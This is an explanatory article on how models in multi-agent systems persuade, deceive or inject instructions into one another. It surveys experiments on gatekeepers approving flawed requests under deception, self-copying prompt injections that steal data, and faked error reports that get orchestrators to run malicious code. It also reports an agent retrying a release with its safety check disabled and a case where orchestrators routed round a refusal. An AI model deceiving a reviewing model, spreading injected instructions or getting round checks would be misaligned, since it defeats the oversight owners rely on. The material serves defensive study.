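# Persuasion between the component models of AI agent systems

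## Why agent systems separate the model that talks from the model that acts

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks. Many agent systems contain several models with different jobs. In some, one model converses with customers or staff while another issues payments, edits files or runs code. In others, one model proposes actions and another approves or blocks them. Builders divide the work partly for convenience and partly for security, since it is unwise to let a model that any stranger can talk to control money. But the models still have to communicate, and their messages can contain false claims or bad arguments as easily as proper requests. How much protection this division gives therefore depends on whether the model that talks can persuade the other to act.

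### Agents, tools and subagents

A language model predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use rather than following a fixed script. The agent works in a loop, in which it plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts.

A tool is a function that ordinary software makes available to the model, such as a mailbox search or a call to a payment service. As the programmer Simon Willison explained in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), the developer tells the model to write a specially formatted line whenever the task needs, say, a search. Ordinary code scans the model's output for that line, runs the search and adds the results to the model's next input. Any check on what an agent does has to happen between the request, when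 the model proposes an action, and the commit, when the system carries it out.

A model's context window is the text it has available at one time. For an agent, this includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, the model's own earlier output and whatever the tools have returned. Long tasks fill the window, which is one reason to split them. A model called an orchestrator divides the task and gives each piece to another model, called a subagent. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, a guide to the company's coding agent, describes a subagent as starting without the conversation history and returning only its result. Subagents can also have different permissions, so a research subagent might only read files while another edits them.

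Most of the benefits in that guide have little to do with security. Subagents keep the main conversation uncluttered, work in parallel and can review code without inheriting the assumptions of whoever wrote it. Developers may therefore separate two models without designing the boundary between them to resist persuasion.

### One stream of text

Conventional programs take in different kinds of input through separate interfaces. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents keep everything in a single context, with textual markers separating the developer's instructions, the user's words and the output of tools. These markers are also text in the same sequence.

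Databases once had a similar problem. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a form field and the database executes it. Programmers can now prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the field's contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because they don't distinguish data from instructions and only predict the next token.

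In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in different role markers and trained simple classifiers to recognise, from a model's internal activity, which marker surrounded a passage. They then applied the classifiers to an ordinary conversation about gardening. The model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% with every line marked as the user's words. The style of the text affected the scores far more than its label did. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the model's confusion about roles was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

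Models can resist such text. In one of the same paper's tests, plain planted commands worked 0–2% of the time against every model except one, against which they worked 26% of the time. However, Ye and colleagues suspect that models mostly recognise familiar attacks and do not track where text came from, so an unfamiliar attack may succeed much more often.

Untrusted content is text that someone other than the system's owner or authorised user could have written, such as a web page or an incoming email. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. Early attacks could be that blunt, but according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective ones now resemble social engineering, the tricks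 fraudsters use to get employees to cooperate. One attack that outside researchers reported, written as a routine office email, worked in half of the tests.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

If a model cannot reliably tell whose instructions it is following, a builder can at least limit the damage from following the wrong ones. Under least privilege, an old rule in computer security, each program and user gets only the authority the job requires. David C relays a version for language models from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model that processes a party's text drops to that party's privileges. Under this version, a model that reads email from strangers should have only the tools its owner would give a stranger.

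Some component still has to hold the authority, though, and others have to send it requests. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes how this can go wrong. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, let customers run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had licensed it to write anywhere in that directory. The company's billing records were stored there too. One customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler was licensed to make it, and the output overwrote the billing information.

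Hardy considered possible fixes. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to that directory, but someone might have a legitimate reason to put output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too. Hardy thought the underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from both the customer who invoked it and the company that installed it, and could not specify which authority it was using for a particular write. Hardy proposed using capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The customer would have had to supply a capability for the billing file, and did not have one.

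Willison described the most dangerous form of prompt injection as a confused deputy attack. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to chains of agents, where an agent with few privileges summarises a document and forwards it to an agent with more. David C considers a language model a worse deputy than the compiler because engineers could repair the compiler, whereas a model is "inherently confusable" and builders can only make its confusion less likely and less harmful.

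On this view, separating the models moves the confused deputy problem from one model to the other. The model that talks to strangers no longer has the authority to act, but the model that does have it now takes requests from the talking model. The separation still helps the builder, because the acting model needs far fewer kinds of input than the talking model, and the builder can choose which kinds it accepts.

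### Three arrangements

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a parcel never came and asks for a $100 refund. The shop's chat model has no access to payments, so it sends the request to a second model that does. But the delivery record lists the parcel as delivered.

The chat model converses with the user and sends requests to other components. The executor is a second model that carries out actions through tools. Information passes between them through a channel, which could be a paragraph of free text or a form with an order number and an amount. Wang and colleagues observe that security research generally treats the user's messages as trusted. A shop can only partly trust a customer's messages, because the customer may ask for a refund but not authorise one. OpenAI compares an agent in this position to a human support worker who can issue refunds and regularly hears from people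 who lie or threaten. A sensible employer expects the worker to be fooled occasionally and uses ordinary software to cap refund amounts.

The right answer in the invented case is not obvious, because delivery records are sometimes wrong and the driver may have left the parcel at another door. But it would be wrong for the executor to pay based on the chat model's message without considering the conflicting record.

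In another arrangement, the agent keeps its tools, but another model, called a gatekeeper, approves or blocks the actions it proposes. The shop's chat model could have the payment tool but need the gatekeeper's approval for each refund. People can do this job, but they do it badly when there are many requests. Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic responded by letting models make many of those decisions. A sender has a narrower task with a gatekeeper than with an executor, because it needs only one approval.

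A system can also separate reading from planning, so that one model reads untrusted content and reports on it to a planner, which decides what to do. In the strict version, Willison's dual-LLM pattern, the model with tools never reads untrusted content and the model that reads it has no tools. In the shop, a reader might tell the planner what is in emails the customer has forwarded. The report is the weak point because it can carry an instruction from the emails to the planner.

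Real systems mix these. For example, Safin and colleagues' test pipeline has a researcher that retrieves documents, a validator that reviews the task and an executor that changes the database.

### Who sends a bad request

Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: prompt injection, overeagerness, an honest mistake, and a goal of the agent's own. A designer of the receiving model can group overeagerness with honest mistakes, which leaves three kinds of sender.

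A misled sender has read injected text and passes on the attacker's goal as if it were part of the job. For example, the shop's chat model might have read a forged carrier email that the customer pasted into the chat.

A sender can also be overeager or mistaken, with no attacker involved. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its log of incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a codebase), and the agent set about deleting branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only local copies. In another, an agent asked to "cancel my job" picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. A similarly overeager chat model, told that the parcel never came, tries to resolve the complaint by telling the executor as a fact that the parcel is lost.

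A sender with its own goal uses the request to get something that neither the shop nor the customer asked for. For example, training might have left the chat model caring more about closing complaints than about the shop's money, so it words its requests in whatever way gets them approved. When its permission checks ran on Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it did not see agents pursuing their own goals in practice, though it evaluated every new model for this.

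These differences affect which defence works. Screening out injected text can stop a sender from being misled, but it doesn't help when the sender is mistaken or has its own goal. A sender with its own goal may also adapt to refusals, which a mistaken sender would not be expected to do. The distinction is blurry, though, because one overeager agent in Anthropic's examples failed a safety check before a software release and tried again with the check switched off. Anthropic's approach is to block the dangerous action whatever produced it, so nobody has to work out first why the sender proposed it.

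### Persuasion, deception, coercion and injection

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classifies attempts by one model to steer another by how they affect the receiver's decision. Persuasion changes what another model does through arguments or framing, without false statements or threats. The chat model might truthfully point out that the customer has ordered from the shop for ten years and that $100 is less than the shop would lose if the orders stopped. Deception gives the other model false premises, such as that the carrier has confirmed the loss. Unlike persuasion, it requires working out what the receiver can't verify and then keeping the story consistent. Coercion threatens the other model with bad consequences or imposes them. For example, the chat model might threaten to report the executor as faulty unless the refund goes through. Smith and colleagues suggest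 that such a threat can work even if models don't suffer, because an agent depends on its tools, its performance scores and the completion of its task.

Prompt injection is classified differently, by whether the receiver wrongly treats a piece of text as an instruction. The text may be an argument, a lie, a threat or simply an order.

Models' behaviour doesn't always fit the definitions. Smith and colleagues had models submit flawed requests to a reviewing model and instructed some of them to persuade it without making anything up. The persuader still made a false claim in 57% of those conversations, compared with 3.5% when it had no instruction to influence the reviewer. False claims also appeared in 42% of the conversations in which the model was instructed to coerce the reviewer.

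The receiving model often cannot tell honest persuasion from deception because it lacks the facts that distinguish them. In the code-review version of the experiment, some submitting models made claims about the surrounding system that they had no way of knowing were true, such as which traffic a load balancer lets through, and the reviewer repeated them as fact. The researchers' scoring could not count these claims as false, as nothing in the materials contradicted them. OpenAI says filters for injected text face a similar problem because at worst they have to detect a lie, often without the necessary context. Threats are the exception, since reviewing models that rejected a request after a threat usually pointed the threat out.

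A message's position can also mislead. Anthropic notes that a subagent receives the orchestrator's instruction where the user's message would be, so any task looks fully authorised. The executor in the shop may receive only a statement that the parcel did not arrive and a request to refund $100. That message could come from a careful chat model serving an honest customer, one fooled by a forged email, or one trying only to close the complaint.

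## How far one model can talk another into approving a request

A model that reviews requests but cannot tell honest senders from dishonest ones has to decide based on the message and any records it can check. Researchers can test how well it decides by having another model argue for a request that should be rejected, then counting how often the reviewer approves it.

Early experiments tested whether models could change each other's opinions, not whether they could win approval for a request. In *Persuade Me If You Can* (2025), Bozdag and colleagues had models try to persuade each other over several turns, and measured both how persuasive each model was and how easily it was persuaded. According to Smith and colleagues' summary of this work, models could reliably shift one another's stated positions, but the researchers had instructed them to persuade, so the models may only have been good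 at following instructions. A gatekeeper also usually has a policy to apply and evidence to consult, which should make it harder to persuade than a model that is only stating an opinion.

### Five settings

Smith and colleagues ran the experiment with a policy and evidence. In three of their five settings, the target is a gatekeeper that should refuse every request because each has a documented flaw.

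One gatekeeper reviews new software features for compliance with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It has a policy of about 450 lines, and the features break it in ways a competent reviewer would catch. One feature, for example, scores employees on their Slack activity for performance reviews without the impact assessment the policy requires. The second gatekeeper reviews code that passes its ordinary tests but contains a flaw, such as login tokens that an attacker could partly predict. It can run a security test that exposes the flaw. The third checks a scientific report on impulsivity in dogs against the analysis plan its authors registered in advance. The draft leaves out a required analysis but states that nothing deviated from the plan.

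In the other two settings the models are peers. In one, two assistants negotiate a meeting time for their respective users, and in the other, two research agents work side by side and post findings to a shared forum.

Conversations with a gatekeeper were limited to eight turns (four messages from each side), the negotiation to 12 and the research to 16. Outside the research setting, the senders were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6, and the targets were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 31B. The researchers aimed for 100 runs in each experimental arm for every combination of sender, target and scenario.

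In the baseline arm, the sender was told to present the request without arguing for it and to accept the decision. In the other arms, it was told to do whatever it took to win approval, using persuasion, deception or coercion. Senders in the coercion arm also had tools for causing trouble, such as filing a report against the gatekeeper or a named employee. The research setting included only the baseline and persuasion arms. It used a partly different set of models and, for most pairs, about 50 baseline runs and 200 persuasion runs.

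### How much approval rose

At baseline, gatekeepers approved about 8% of the flawed requests. Smith and colleagues estimated the increase in two ways. To find the effect of assigning the prompt, they compared all runs in which the sender was told to influence the gatekeeper, even those in which it refused or broke the rules, with all baseline runs. To find the effect when influence is attempted, they kept only the treated runs in which the sender used its assigned method and no forbidden one. The table gives both effects in percentage points, pooled across the three kinds of review, and then the effect of assigning the prompt for each kind.

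| Sender's instruction | When attempted, pooled | Prompt assigned, pooled | Privacy review | Code review | Methodology review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | +35.5 | +31.2 | +36.9 | +31.4 | +13.6 |
| Persuasion | +17.7 | +18.9 | +16.2 | +27.4 | +10.4 |
| Coercion | +15.0 | +5.7 | no detectable effect | +13.9 | +8.6 |

Instructing one model to persuade another raised the approval rate for flawed requests from about 8% to more than 25%, and instructing it to deceive raised the rate to nearly 40%.

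The estimates for coercion differ mainly because Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a sender, refused to coerce in 95% of its runs. The higher figure is doubtful because it rests on about a fifth of the treated runs, and the gatekeeper may have been more likely to approve in those runs anyway. The researchers therefore also divided the rise in approvals by the rise in attempts, which uses every run. Assigning the coercion prompt raised approvals by 5.9 points and the share of runs containing a threat by 62 points, so a threat adds an estimated 5.9 / 0.62, or about 9.5 points. The same method gives 20.4 points for persuasion and 41.7 for a false claim.

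These averages cover very different pairs. In the privacy review, Opus 4.6 with orders to persuade raised Gemma's approvals by 46 points. None of the six senders managed a significant rise against Sonnet 4.6 in that review, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered its approvals by 9 points. But in the code review, Opus 4.6 raised the approvals of the same Sonnet 4.6 by 57 points, and Kimi K2.6 raised them by 41. A builder who had tested Sonnet 4.6 only on privacy requests would have thought it nearly immovable. (The figures for single pairs are rough, since the samples could reliably detect only effects of about 13 to 25 points or more.)

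Persuasion worked best in the code review, surprisingly, since the gatekeeper there had the strictest instructions. Under its policy, urgency, business pressure and consequences for the organisation had no bearing on how severe a flaw was, whereas the privacy gatekeeper had permission to interpret its policy reasonably. Strict wording and a working security test were therefore not enough to prevent persuasion, but the settings differ in other ways, so the result doesn't show that strict wording backfires.

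### Bargaining and shared research

In the negotiation, each assistant's preferred slot clashed with a meeting the other side already had, and one slot suited both. At baseline, the sender nearly always settled for an acceptable slot and won its preferred one in only 2.7% of runs. When told to persuade, it won its preferred slot in 36.3% of runs, but another 34.9% ended with no meeting. Smith and colleagues scored the preferred slot as 1, an acceptable one as 0.5 and anything else as 0, and persuasion did not raise the sender's average score.

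When Sonnet 4.6 was the target of persuasion, it offered a compromise in 94% of runs and gave the sender its preferred slot in about 1%, while the sender mostly held out until time ran out. Gemma gave up the slot in 47% of runs and GPT-5.4 mini in 62%. Deception worked on all three targets. It won the preferred slot in 69.7% of runs, ended without a deal in 13.4%, and raised the average score from 0.51 to 0.78. Coercion won the slot in 53.5% of runs and ended without a deal in 44.7%, but a configuration mistake had cut those negotiations to eight turns, so some of the failed ones might have reached agreement with more time.

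In the research setting, which tested a slower kind of influence, two agents were looking for better ways to train a strong model on labels from a weaker one. One agent, the sender, had a hidden objective to draw its colleague away from the colleague's assigned approach, and could do so only through forum posts. This raised the rate at which the colleague changed direction by 21.4 points on average. When the colleague was Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose by 67 points with Opus 4.7 as the sender and by 62 with another copy of Sonnet 4.6, while GPT-5.4 mini had no effect.

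The researchers found little fabrication in these runs, so they are the study's best evidence that a model can steer another by choosing and framing true findings, though the sender did conceal its purpose. The target also seems more likely to change direction in longer runs. In a pilot with one pair, it did so in 20% of 15 eight-turn runs and 64% of 207 sixteen-turn runs. However, another language model judged when the target had changed direction, and such a change is not necessarily an error.

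### What moved the gatekeepers

Senders told only to persuade often made false claims anyway, but persuasion also worked without them. When Smith and colleagues exclude the runs with a detectable falsehood, the rise in approvals is nearly the same. Those runs made up 57% of all runs and produced 62% of the approvals, only slightly more than their share.

The most common technique was an appeal to authority, which senders used in 87% of persuasion runs. For example, they said that the request agreed with expert opinion or served higher-level goals. That frequency does not show that the technique worked, but there is some separate evidence that it might. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) reports Bajaj and Tiganj's finding that models accept claims more readily from sources that call themselves experts, even when the claims are wrong.

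In the deception arm, gatekeepers approved 43% of requests when the sender made a false claim and 27% when it didn't. Nearly all of that gap came from the privacy review, where the figures were 48% and 16%. In the code review they were 48% and 44%, because senders there could often succeed without contradicting any document. They made claims about the company's systems that reviewers couldn't check but repeated as fact. In the shop, a chat model might similarly claim that the carrier's drivers often mark parcels as delivered before dropping them off. Nothing in the order record contradicts that, and if the executor accepts it, the delivery record is no longer a reason to refuse.

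Language models also did this scoring. Human annotators judged 85% of the false-claim findings they checked to be correct, so the shares are approximate.

Gatekeepers dealt with threats more easily. In 77% of rejections that followed a threat, the gatekeeper wrote that the threat had no bearing on its assessment, even when rejection put a named employee at risk. Gatekeepers that approved a request after a threat never gave the threat as a reason. Frequent threats didn't lead to more approvals either. Kimi K2.6 made threats in 98% of its coercion runs and Opus 4.6 in almost none, but each won approval in 18% of them.

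One reading is that only the arguments accompanying the threats mattered. Another, which Smith and colleagues borrow from the study of coercion between states, is that the arguments gave the gatekeeper a respectable reason to yield to the threats. The transcripts aren't enough to decide between these readings, because a model's stated reason for approving a request may not be what caused the approval. Either way, a gatekeeper that resists threats may still be easy to deceive.

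### More chances to say yes

The treated runs changed the sender's instruction but also gave the gatekeeper more chances to approve. A baseline run ended at the gatekeeper's first decision. A treated run ended early only if the gatekeeper approved. After a rejection the sender could try again, so the gatekeeper could decide up to four times. A gatekeeper unaffected by the sender's arguments might therefore still approve more often in the treated runs.

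If each decision were an independent draw with the baseline's 7.7% chance of approval, the chance of at least one approval over four decisions would be 1 − 0.923⁴, or about 27%. That is roughly the rate in the persuasion arm, so on that assumption persuasion would have had no effect.

The assumption is surely too strong, since the gatekeeper can see that it has just rejected the same request, and why. The differences between pairs are also evidence against it, since Sonnet 4.6 had the same extra chances in the privacy review but did not approve more often under persuasion. The researchers could have settled the question by having a sender resubmit the request several times without arguing for it, but they did not run that comparison.

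The closest comparison Smith and colleagues have is the treated runs in which the sender never made the attempt it was told to make. Gatekeepers approved these more often than comparable baseline runs, by 18 points in the deception arm, 7 in the persuasion arm and 6 in the coercion arm. They attribute part of this excess to the extra chances and the rest to influence that their scoring missed, such as the uncheckable claims about deployment. Correcting for the excess lowers the effect of a false claim from 41.7 points to about 36 and that of a threat from 9.5 to about 6. The effect of persuasion does not change, though its correction rests on only 153 runs without an attempt.

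Deception therefore has a large effect under any of these calculations. Persuasion probably has an effect too, though its size is less certain, and threats add little. The extra chances are a design weakness in themselves, because an agent in a deployed system can often resubmit a request until it is approved.

### Capability and inclination

The senders argued for flawed requests because the researchers had told them to. The results show how far these models can persuade one another, but not how often they would try without being told. The baseline doesn't show that either, because its instructions forbade advocacy. A deployed agent typically gets neither instruction, but it has a task to finish and needs a gatekeeper's approval to do so.

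Smith and colleagues asked product managers and compliance staff whether the privacy scenario was realistic. The respondents recognised the pressure to approve, but doubted that anyone would knowingly submit a feature that broke the rules. People who submit such features usually believe the features comply or fall in a grey area.

How much this gap matters depends on the kind of sender. If injected text has misled the sender, the attacker has supplied the instruction, so the experiment is a reasonable model of the danger. For an overeager sender, the evidence is only indirect. When the researchers asked senders afterwards whether they had said anything they believed false, those in the persuasion arm admitted it in only about a third of the runs that contained a false claim. Some of the others may have been hiding it, but many may have come to believe a stronger case than the documents supported,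 as one would expect of an overeager model. For a sender with its own goal, the study shows only that some models decline some methods. The two Claude models almost never made threats, even when instructed to coerce.

A model can also sway another with an explanation that was not written to persuade. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) had seven models with downloadable weights label short texts as sarcastic or literal, label others as positive or negative, and answer yes-or-no common-sense questions. Each model explained its answer before it was told of any disagreement. When two models disagreed, the researchers showed one of them the other's answer and explanation and asked it to reconsider. They repeated every step ten times to measure how far its answers shifted. On a scale from 0 (no shift) to 1 (a complete shift), most scores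 were above 0.5, which is a large effect for a single message.

Giving way was not always a mistake here, because one of the two answers was right and the score does not record which. The result is still worrying for anyone who relies on a second model as an independent check.

### The receiving model matters more

Laustsen and colleagues found that scores varied about twice as much across the models being influenced (standard deviation 0.19) as across the models doing the influencing (0.10). This suggests that a builder gains more by carefully choosing the model that approves requests than by worrying about how persuasive the requesting model is.

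Neither consistency nor size is a reliable guide to choosing a model that resists persuasion. Across all the models in the study, those that answered more consistently when asked alone tended to be easier to persuade. Gemma 27B, for example, labelled 99.95% of the sarcasm texts consistently on its own, but its influence score of 0.89 was among the highest. When models of different sizes from the same family disagreed, the larger one had no systematic advantage.

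Using a different model as the checker has mixed results too. GPT-OSS 20B gave way 17% to 79% less to other models than to copies of itself, depending on the task, while Llama 70B gave way 13% to 27% more. A dissenting message strengthened the original answer in 7% to 15% of interactions on average, and this effect was strongest with Qwen 72B. The only reliable approach is to test the particular pair of models.

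Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, found that weaker models were easier to persuade, which seems to conflict with this. Their factual test differed in that it used only questions the target had first answered correctly, and another model then argued for a wrong option. A more capable model can use its knowledge to resist such an argument, but that knowledge helps much less when it has to judge whether a short remark is sarcastic or whether a customer is telling the truth about a parcel. Like Laustsen and colleagues, they found that the persuading model's strength mattered less than the target's. They also found that models were easier to persuade on matters of opinion than on matters of fact.

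### Reasoning as a weapon and a defence

Zhao and colleagues were mainly interested in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. A persuader can keep this thinking private or include it in its message. Persuaders that included it changed the target's correct answer to the wrong one 21 percentage points more often on average. Thinking before writing the message had no consistent effect on its own.

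To test whether good argument explained this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thinking with other text. Persuaders succeeded 46.3% of the time without the thinking and 65.8% with it. Random tokens of the same length gave 61.6%, and meaningless padding gave 62.3%. Repeating the conclusion over and over worked better than the actual reasoning, at 70.9%.

The content of the thinking still had some effect on the targets. Success fell to 32.4% when the researchers substituted another model's thinking about the same question, which often didn't fit the conclusion. A long argument was therefore less persuasive when it pointed the wrong way, but otherwise length and repetition seem to have made it more persuasive. If a gatekeeper reads free text, a thorough message is thus poor evidence that the request is sound. Most deployed systems don't pass raw thinking from one model to another, but any long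 message might have a similar effect.

Targets that reasoned before responding also gave up correct answers less often, by 3.4 points when the persuader kept its thinking private and by 10.4 when it didn't. Asking an ordinary model to think step by step helped too, but less. Telling targets to check a message's logic and evidence and to look out for unsupported claims lowered persuasion in every target tested, but the researchers tried this against only one, fairly weak persuader. They warn that a cleverer one might get round the instruction, and that the instruction can also make a model reject valid corrections.

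The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the factual test always put the correct answer at option A and the wrong one at option D. Swapping the positions changed the rates but preserved the pattern between models.

These results bear on the approval experiments because Smith and colleagues had switched reasoning off in their gatekeepers, while the senders reasoned before every message. A gatekeeper that reasons would probably let fewer bad requests through, but it would be unlikely to solve the problem of claims it can't check. In the negotiation both sides reasoned, and deception still got the sender its preferred slot in more than two-thirds of runs. Neither assistant could see the other's calendar, so neither could verify claims about it by reasoning alone.

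### Long conversations and longer chains

These exchanges were all fairly short, but in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) had two models talk for 30 turns. One model, the target, played a person with a profile from a US social survey, and the other, the influencer, tried to make the target's beliefs more extreme. The influencer worked on either a belief the target already considered important or one it considered trivial, such as whether rainy days are more productive than sunny ones. Every five turns, the researchers asked the target how much the belief mattered to it, how it felt about people who disagreed, how much money and time it would give, and whether it would support violence.

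Both approaches made the answers more extreme than neutral conversation did, but reinforcing an existing belief worked better on every measure. The shift spread to related beliefs but mostly did not reach unrelated ones, which suggests that the target was not just drifting towards higher numbers. Most of the shift happened early in the conversation. Seckin and colleagues tried several tactics, including flattery and unverified claims, and none was best on every measure.

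This is weak evidence about gatekeepers, because a single small model, Llama 3.1 8B, played both roles, and saying in a questionnaire that one would donate money is not the same as issuing a payment. It does give a reason to test whether a sender does better by appealing to priorities the gatekeeper already has than by arguing against its policy. For example, a chat model might present a doubtful refund as fair treatment of the customer.

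One model can also influence another through an intermediary. Zhao and colleagues had one model persuade a second, which then tried to persuade a third. On factual questions, much of the effect could disappear. In one chain, the original persuader succeeded 54.2% of the time when it addressed the final target directly, and 19.6% when a weaker model stood between them. The researchers think the intermediary often accepted the conclusion but couldn't rebuild the argument well enough to convince another model. On matters of opinion, they report that an intermediary could strengthen the influence, but the rise in their example, from 63.9% to 65.5%, is so small that it mainly shows the influence survived the extra step.

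## Injected instructions that pass from one agent to the next

In Zhao and colleagues' chains of models, an intermediary often weakened an argument by passing on the conclusion without the reasoning. This affects injected instructions less because they need no supporting reasoning, so they can survive a summary that keeps only what to do next. They may even become more effective when passed on, because the second agent receives them from another agent in its system rather than from an unfamiliar web page.

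### From a web page to a colleague's request

Suppose the customer with the missing parcel sends the shop's chat model a link to a tracking page. Someone has added a sentence to that page, perhaps hidden from human visitors, claiming that the carrier has accepted the loss and telling support systems to refund the order. The chat model reads the page and treats the sentence as part of its task. It then asks the executor for a $100 refund, explaining in its own words that the carrier has confirmed the loss.

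The executor receives a short, polite request from the component that normally sends it requests, but never the page itself. The request leaves out the web address, the odd placement of the sentence and the fact that a stranger wrote it. If the chat model had quoted the sentence and named the page, the executor could at least have checked why a tracking page contained instructions.

An injection can also pass between agents unchanged if the first agent copies it into its output or both agents read the same text. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tested an extreme case, in which a single model call chose the actions of two robots, Alice and Bob, from one prompt containing what each had observed. Text planted only in Alice's observations misdirected Bob in every run, though there were only five runs per condition.

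### Why filters at the edge miss it

A common defence is a filter that inspects outside text before the first model reads it. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, explains that filtering suits a plain chatbot because checking its one input and one output covers everything. A chain of agents has many inputs, most of them from other agents. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, point out that a filter at the edge never inspects these internal messages. Google's guide to securing customer-service agents likewise calls traditional perimeter security "blind to how your agent behaves internally".

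Also putting filters inside the system won't stop the injection if they only search for suspicious wording. Once the planted sentence has become a request for a $100 refund, it looks just like the messages the channel is meant to carry.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested how well filters detect text like this. They built 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In one version, the clause falsely claimed that the recipient's AI assistant already had permission to reply, and in the other it said only that an automated reply would be fine. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's classifier for spotting injections, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The emails came from outsiders rather than other agents, but a classifier that can't spot a false permission in an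 email is unlikely to spot one in another agent's request.

### Instructions that copy themselves

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) studied injections that spread by copying themselves. In the test system, one agent read an email, PDF or web page, and others, such as a summariser and an editor, refined the answer in turn. All the agents ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The injected text contained instructions for an agent to abandon its task, carry out the attacker's instead, and copy the whole text into its output, where the next agent would read it.

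The planted text could also include a note that each agent added to. In the data-theft version, an agent with access to a database put personal records into the note, and a later agent that could write code sent them to the attacker. Neither agent read the original document. Dividing the permissions between them didn't protect the records, because the planted text contained instructions for each agent.

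Lee and Tiwari compared this copying injection with a simpler one that told the first agent to pass on a single order. When every agent could see the full message history, the copying version usually did better, by about 14% with GPT-4o and 209% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The exception was data theft with more than three agents, where the simpler version did better because copying the text was an extra step that each agent could get wrong. When agents saw only part of the history, the copying version succeeded about 20% less often, because it stopped spreading if any agent failed to copy the text. The simpler version rarely got past the second agent under those conditions.

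The infection succeeded more often against GPT-4o than against the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. When an attack on GPT-4o failed, the model had usually ignored the planted text, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo often garbled the copy or did nothing useful. But when GPT-4o did follow the text, it carried out the attack accurately.

In a second experiment, agents in a simulated town chatted in pairs and stored memories of what they heard. A model rated the importance of each memory from 1 to 10, and agents mostly recalled those with high ratings. The infection died out within about three turns unless the planted text also included a request for a high rating. GPT-4o's average rating of the text was 1.94 without the request and 10 with it. With the request, the infection reached all ten agents in the smallest town in about five turns.

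Lee and Tiwari also tried a defence called tagging, in which the system puts the sending agent's name in front of each message. Tagging alone lowered attack success by only 5%, which makes sense because a tag naming the summariser, for example, doesn't show where the summariser got the message. Marking agents' messages with a special symbol still let through 76% of attacks once the researchers had adapted the attack to it, but marking and tagging together stopped them all. The researchers wrote these attacks by hand and warn that automatically generated ones might get through.

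Both models are now old, and a small recent test found that injections spread much less. In a group chat described in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), an injection got one agent to reveal a secret, but the other two agents did not repeat it. In a system with a coordinating agent and subagents, one attack failed in all five trials when the attacker sent it once, but succeeded in three of five when the attacker repeated it up to 15 times. These samples are tiny, but the second result resembles Smith and colleagues' experiments, in which the gatekeepers had several chances to approve a request.

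### False reports from honest agents

An attack can spread without copying itself if the agents restate it. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, noticed that subagents send an orchestrator both the content it asked for, such as the text of a file, and status reports on the work, such as whether the file opened and what went wrong. The orchestrator uses these reports to decide which agent to call next, so an attacker who can fake one can influence that decision.

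Triedman and colleagues planted text that looked like an error message and recommended running the attacker's code as the remedy. When an unsuspecting user asked the system to look at a web page or file containing this text, the subagent that opened it reported the error to the orchestrator as real, and the orchestrator told another agent to run the code. The researchers describe this as laundering the attacker's request, and as an instance of the confused deputy problem.

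The tests covered three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models (Crew AI worked only with the OpenAI models). In the main attack, which used a web page, the systems ran the malicious code in 45% to 64% of trials, depending on the framework and orchestrator. Three older injection templates worked in at most 1% of trials. GPT-4o never ran malicious code when a user asked for it directly, and it usually refused explicitly. However, systems built on GPT-4o ran the disguised code in 58% to 90% of trials.

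Sometimes an agent recognised the danger, but this didn't protect the system. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent wrote a warning that the code was malicious but then reported success to the orchestrator, and the orchestrator told the agent to run the code. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to produce malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some instead, and a third agent ran it. Orchestrators are useful because they try another way when one agent fails, and these orchestrators treated a refusal like any other failure. A builder who wants the system to stop when an agent refuses therefore has to program that explicitly.

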